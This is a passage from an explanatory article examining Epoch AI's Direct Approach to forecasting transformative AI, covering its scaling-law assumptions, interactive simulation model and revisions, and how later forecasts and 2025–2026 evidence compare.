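The refit lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about 400, and rounding in the published constants accounts for only a factor of two of this. The refitted figure also depends heavily on which training runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five outlying runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and including them lowers the requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the refitted figure.

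*Now THIS is forecasting*, by Convergence Analysis, compared the constants in an Epoch notebook that uses full distributions and somewhat different assumptions. The median compute requirement fell from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI's web page for the interactive model gives A as 306 instead of 406. This may be a misprint, since Convergence Analysis lists 406 among the original constants it ran in the notebook. An A of 306 would reduce the example's 10³⁵ FLOP by slightly more than half.

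### Comparison with effective horizon length

Both k-performance and Cotra's effective horizon length describe how long a task is, but they affect training differently. A longer horizon delays feedback in Cotra's forecast, whereas in the Direct Approach the model gets feedback on every token, however long the task. Longer tasks need more compute in the Direct Approach because the model must imitate people more precisely, so that evidence that its output isn't human builds up more slowly.

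Compute rises in proportion to Cotra's horizon, but it rises much faster with k, because raising k tenfold means shrinking the gap between the loss and E tenfold. With the published scaling-law constants, halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute, and shrinking it tenfold takes about three million times as much. Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relationship between compute and k-performance as linear, but their chart shows a straight line only because both axes are logarithmic.

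Small disagreements about k therefore lead to very large disagreements about compute. The 80% interval for k spans only about two orders of magnitude, compared with nine for Cotra's horizon lengths, but it translates into 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The slowdown factor has an equally large effect in the opposite direction, because a model needs less training to fool a less perceptive judge.

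If k and the slowdown factor vary independently, Epoch's distributions imply an 80% interval from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the published constants, and from about 10²⁵ to 10⁴⁰ with the refitted ones. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the scaling law itself. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs than Cotra's model, but its range is nearly as wide as the one Barnett and Besiroglu criticised.

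Epoch AI adjusted the distribution in two ways before using it in forecasts. It reduced the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because training runs of around that size had not produced TAI by 2023. It also moved the distribution closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, multiplying the distance by 5/7, to turn an upper bound into something more like a central estimate. If the scaling is in orders of magnitude, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP becomes about 10³². Epoch AI reasoned that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models like today's remain the dominant approach.

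### Is E the entropy of text?

Researchers estimate the constant E from one kind of model trained on one collection of text. It shows where the loss of those models seems to level off. The loss of another architecture might level off at a different value, and a different collection of text would have a different entropy. Yet people still commonly interpret E as entropy, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does.

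Barnett has defended the interpretation in principle, arguing that the limiting loss should equal the entropy of the language if the class of possible models is broad enough. He concedes that real models might have a higher limiting loss, for example because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text.

Even a small error in E would matter. If the true entropy were 0.01 below E, an ideal judge would always gain at least 0.01 of evidence per token. With a slowdown factor of 53, the k-performance could then never exceed about 9,300 tokens, well short of the 21,000 target, however much compute developers used. The refitted E is 0.12 higher than the original and has a standard error of 0.03, so existing data can't rule out an error of 0.01.

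### Extending the law to 10³⁵ FLOP

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the example with the published constants extends the scaling law by more than 11 orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the relationship between compute and loss within their own data. They also had more text than their models used. A developer without 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens of fresh text would have to repeat data or generate it, and the fitted law doesn't cover either case.

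*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the Chinchilla guidance on dividing compute between parameters (N) and data (D) is robust. This supports the choice of N and D for a given budget, but the Direct Approach also depends on the loss continuing to fall along the same curve far beyond the scale of any existing model.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed the method for Epoch, considered this the largest source of uncertainty. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and recommended publication. But he pointed out that the scaling law also has several free parameters and a freely chosen form, so Barnett and Besiroglu's complaint about Cotra's model partly applies to their own. He described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound and thought they should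 have made this clearer.

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the form of the scaling law and its constants are uncertain, and that the law strictly applies only to the models and data it was fitted to. Those models were trained on general text, but the forecast's k is for scientific papers. OpenAI measured the faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 on its own code, so that result doesn't show how well the law applies to scientific papers either.

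### Writing papers and doing science

A model could also write convincing papers without being able to do the research. Scientists have to run experiments and observe the world, and the patterns they discover may not be in any existing text, since new discoveries are almost by definition unlike earlier papers.

Barnett agrees that science takes more than thinking well. He says he is trying to estimate when models will be able to reason reliably over long stretches of text, and he questions the assumption that TAI would follow directly. He doesn't think imitation limits models to repeating what they have read, since language models were already writing original poetry in 2023. This is a reasonable defense of the estimate for reasoning, but it leaves the bound on TAI incomplete, because a model that passes the judge's test might still need laboratory access or further training before it could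 transform the economy.

### Measuring human judges

The slowdown factor assumes that people are slower than an ideal judge by the same proportion whatever they read. Sempere doubted this. He argued that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that judges might also treat evidence for one answer as evidence for the other. He also worried about models whose output is nearly indistinguishable from a person's most of the time but is occasionally easy to recognize as a machine's, as when image generators drew malformed hands.

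Suppose a model matches human writing perfectly except for one obvious blunder every 1,000 tokens, of a kind no human would make. Its loss is only about 0.001 above E, so with a slowdown factor of 53 the formula gives a k-performance of about 93,000 tokens. But anyone who recognises the blunder will identify the model after about 1,000 tokens on average. The formula therefore overstates this model's k-performance about 90-fold, and a forecaster relying on it would greatly underestimate the compute needed.

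Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor and test whether it is constant. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a language model wrote it. The researchers would give them practice and reward them for speed and for being correct about as often as their stated confidence implied. They would then compare how much text the volunteers needed with how much an ideal judge would need. Epoch AI had no reliable data of this kind when it released the interactive model in 2023, and it called the slowdown factor perhaps the model's most subjective input.

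In the meantime, Barnett used his own impression of Chinchilla. Someone who thinks it can stay coherent for the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, should choose a slowdown factor between 10 and 50. He extended the corresponding lines on the chart to the length of a scientific paper and got a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but hoped it would be a better foundation than existing models.

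An experiment with human judges would narrow the range, but it would have to measure the slowdown factor precisely, because with the published constants, a twofold error in that factor changes the compute requirement about 90-fold. The experiment also wouldn't show what k-performance TAI requires. To investigate that, Barnett and Besiroglu suggested starting with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where researchers could compare the method's upper bounds with the compute that successful programs used.

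## From compute to dates: the simulations and their record

A compute requirement gives a date only when a forecaster combines it with a projection of what developers will be able to afford. In 2023 Epoch AI combined the Direct Approach with its measured trends in the Direct Approach Interactive Model. The tool simulates the coming decades many times. Each simulation draws a compute requirement and a set of growth rates from probability distributions, then steps forward a year at a time. TAI arrives in the first year in which:

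spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain > requirement

Spending is the cost of the largest training run. The compute requirement assumes 2023 algorithms. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of simulations in which TAI arrives by that year.

### One simulation with central values

| Input | 2023 value | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $61 million | 3× |
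| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3× |
| Algorithmic gain | 1 | 1.8× |
| Effective compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7× |

The tool estimates FLOP per dollar from the number of operations a $5,000 chip performs before its owner replaces it. Owners replace chips after three years if performance improves by 30% a year, and after twelve if it stops improving. The rate of algorithmic progress starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image classifiers, about 2.5 times a year. Epoch's staff lowered this to about 1.8 by guessing how well it carries over to potentially transformative models.

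In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, written in May 2023, Barnett centred his own estimate of the requirement on 10³² FLOP, about four million times the 2023 value in the table. If compute grows sevenfold a year, it would reach that level in just under eight years, which puts TAI around 2031.

The full model also includes gains from specialised chips of about 26% a year at the central value, and a limit on spending as a share of world output. The middle value of that limit is 0.14%, or about $200 billion in 2031, whereas tripling every year would take spending to $400 billion. The chip gains and the spending limit nearly cancel, so the date stays within a year of 2031.

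Epoch AI's 5/7 adjustment, which brings the upper bound closer to a central estimate, has a larger effect. It lowers a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³², which at sevenfold growth moves the date from 2034 to 2031. Including the spending limit and specialised chips widens the gap to about five years, because the last few orders of magnitude must come almost entirely from better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI justified some reduction but gave no derivation for the fraction 5/7.

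### The output and its revisions

The tool's default settings give a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and a median year of 2029. The table compares this with Cotra's 2020 model and Barnett's personal forecast from May 2023. Barnett's figures cover the years before each date.

| | Cotra's model | Interactive model | Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 57% | 18% |
| By 2050 | 47% | 85% | 54% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 91% | 78% |
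| Median year | 2052 | 2029 | 2045 |

The interactive model's figures reflect several revisions. In July 2023 Epoch AI added the adjustment for the upper bound and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the estimate from image classifiers. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations.

The October revision raised the growth rate of spending. Epoch AI had used the trend for the largest training runs, which gave growth of 34% to 91% a year. It switched to the trend for all significant runs, which gave 146% to 246%. Before any limit on spending is applied, the old central rate would bring spending to about $3 billion by 2031, while the new one would bring it to $400 billion. In the worked example, this change alone brings TAI forward from 2034 to 2031.

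Until January 2024, the tool also showed only simulations in which TAI arrived by 2100. The current 57% would appear as 63% under that convention. Epoch AI turned off the interactive controls in March 2024, but the code is still available.

Rebuilding the model from the page's appendix gives later dates, because the appendix still lists the old spending rate and the poll's estimate of algorithmic progress. With those values, effective compute grows about 4.9-fold a year and the example reaches 10³² FLOP around 2033. The appendix also has a probable misprint. The text caps the gain from specialised chips at 250-fold, but the formula takes the larger of the projected gain and 250.

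### The forecasters' own dates

Epoch AI warned that the tool's output was not its authors' overall view of when TAI will arrive. Barnett put the chance of TAI before 2030 at 18%, compared with the tool's 57%, and the chance before 2043 at 47%. He allowed for regulation, wars and other delays, and for the possibility that the model was wrong. He also used a stricter test of arrival, requiring visible effects such as world output exceeding its previous peak by 30%. In the tool, TAI arrives as soon as somebody can afford the training run.

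He gave only about a 1% chance of this happening within four years, partly because there were too few chips. He estimated that the world's AI hardware in 2023 could perform at most 10²² FLOP per second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that hardware could run about ten million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labour force of around three billion. Even with the right software, developers would have needed years to manufacture enough hardware.

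In 2025 Epoch's forecasters still gave widely different dates. On a podcast that March, Barnett expected the capabilities needed for 30% annual growth within 10 to 15 years, or perhaps sooner, but was only 70% to 80% sure that they would lead to it. Erdil, on the same podcast, expected an AI system able to do any remote job in about 30 years. A month later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it might come around 2045, a decade earlier than his March estimate. Patel's episode description gives "2045+" for both Erdil and Besiroglu, but Besiroglu said in the interview that his date was about five years earlier than Erdil's.

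Besiroglu reasoned from capabilities instead of loss. Over the previous decade, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained roughly one major capability for every three orders of magnitude, first game playing, then language, then abstract reasoning. He thought that fully automating remote work might require several more capabilities, such as staying coherent over long periods and acting independently. But he saw room for compute to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before training took a sizeable share of world output. On this view, the number of missing capabilities matters more than the distance to a single compute threshold, and scaling laws don't predict that number.

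According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by 2022 Cotra had also moved her own median earlier, to 2040. In January 2026 she gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts across the board by the end of that year.

### Re-running the older models

Other forecasters kept the structure of the older models and changed the inputs. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who had earlier measured chip prices for Epoch, adapted Cotra's model. He assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also assumed that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's operations per second, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. Finally, he moved some weight from the evolution and genome anchors to the others. The median forecast moved from 2052 to 2036. By December 2023 he thought 2036 was too late and expected AGI by 2030.

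Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop that both Cotra's model and Epoch's tool leave out. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts investment and helps with research, which speeds up further automation. Under its default settings, the model predicts full automation around 2040. Epoch AI reports that removing the effects of partial automation moves the date to 2053, 13 years later.

In early 2026 Scott Alexander wrote that AI's contribution to its own development had barely begun to have effects. Later that year METR, which tests advanced AI systems, examined that contribution in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of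 the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025. He made two changes:

- He replaced the original growth in effective compute, about 2.5 times a year, with Epoch's estimates, which came to about 12 times. This moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034.
- He assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, the step from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so this lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

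Together, the changes produced a date of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower budget growth and settled on about 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. The 2.5% figure is a judgement, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In his most aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

Alexander used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's dates were too late, and concluded that her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. He wrote that she and Davidson had expected a gain of about 30% a year, compared with 200% in Epoch's data. He put total growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times they had expected, and said Epoch's numbers moved Davidson's model to 2030. But in Crox's calculation, those numbers alone move it only to late 2034, and the rest of the shift depends on the lower requirement.

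Alexander's 3.6 is also hard to reconcile with Crox's 2.5. For the years from 2025, Cotra assumes factors of 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for hardware and 1.3 for algorithms, which multiply to about 2.5. Alexander gives 3.6 again as Epoch's figure for growth in physical compute alone.

With 2.5 as the starting point, algorithms account for a little over half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and physical compute accounts for the rest. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI measured in November 2026, and algorithms improve threefold, physical compute accounts for more of the error. Algorithms are the main source of error only if they improve well over threefold a year, as Ho's later estimate of tenfold would imply.

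Alexander also repeats Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra entered growth rates as single values, as if they were known, which made her forecast too certain. This criticism applies whichever rate was furthest off. If she had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown how much the result depended on algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least.

### What horizon length costs in years

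When effective compute grows faster, disagreements about the compute requirement also change the forecast date less. In Cotra's model, a horizon a thousand times longer needs a thousand times more compute, which delays the date by the time effective compute takes to grow a thousandfold.

| Growth in effective compute | Horizon 1,000 times longer | Cotra's whole range, a factor of a billion |
|---|---|---|
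| 2.5× a year | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 3.6× a year | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| 10.7× a year | 2.9 years | 9 years |

Alexander concludes that the choice between anchors hardly matters, because the higher and lower ones offset each other, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result. Nine years is still a long time, though, when forecasters disagree over whether TAI will come in 2030 or 2040. The delay would also lengthen if budgets stopped growing. A thousandfold increase would then take 4.6 years, with chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of three.

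### METR's time horizon

Alexander also judges the anchors by the METR time horizon, which is a different kind of horizon from Cotra's. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and reports the length of the tasks an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, and their time horizons were approaching a full day when Alexander wrote, so he considers Cotra's short horizon anchor ruled out. He finds horizons of years unlikely because most human projects are shorter or can be split into shorter pieces.

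The METR time horizon measures what a finished system can do, whereas effective horizon length concerns feedback during training. A model can learn mostly from next-word prediction, with feedback on every word, and still complete tasks that take a person hours. Long METR time horizons are therefore compatible with short effective horizons and may even be evidence for them, although models also go through reinforcement learning, in which feedback may not come until the end of a long task.

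A fairer test of the short horizon anchor is whether developers have reached its median of 10³¹ FLOP, which assumes 2020 algorithms. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, that equals about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute, about a hundredth of the median. If they improved tenfold a year, it equals 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, which exceeds the median, so the anchor's median estimate has already failed.

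METR time horizons have grown faster than forecasters expected. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest time METR's tasks could measure.

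### The record to late 2026

Epoch's tool was about right on physical compute at first. In the worked example, growth in spending and FLOP per dollar together multiplies compute by 3.9 each year. The largest training run of 2025 would then use 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The same growth implies 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, more than any run with a public estimate.

By then, leading developers were no longer relying on ever larger pretraining runs. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, although OpenAI's earlier pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the company's largest models may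 have used more.

Capabilities improved anyway. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in the year's evidence both an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics and AI's continuing difficulty running a business. Erdil had already conceded in 2025 that he was too pessimistic about mathematics, but he considered it one of hundreds of inputs that economic growth needs.

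Epoch's staff had expected that a model able to imitate real scientific papers would be transformative. AI now produces original mathematics worth publishing, but TAI by Barnett's definition has not arrived. Proofs may be unusually well suited to AI, since a computer can check them, which gives clear feedback during training.

It is harder to say whether models reached this level with less compute than imitation would need. With a slowdown factor of 53 and 2022 algorithms, imitating people over the length of one paper takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP using the published scaling-law constants, or 2 × 10²⁹ using the refitted ones. Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to between 10²⁸ and 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, depending on whether algorithms became three or ten times more efficient each year. That is far below the first estimate but may be above the second.

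Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with a capability index for several OpenAI models gives clearer evidence. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but o3 scores 149 on the index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. The Direct Approach infers competence from loss, so it would show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3 and would rank GPT-4.5 above both.

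Barnett and Besiroglu called their estimate an upper bound, which allowed for methods that need less compute than imitation. Reinforcement learning appears to be such a method for mathematics and programming. Success with less compute than the bound is consistent with it but doesn't show that it is correct. To test the bound, a developer would have to train a model that imitates experts as closely as the bound requires and find out whether it can do their work.
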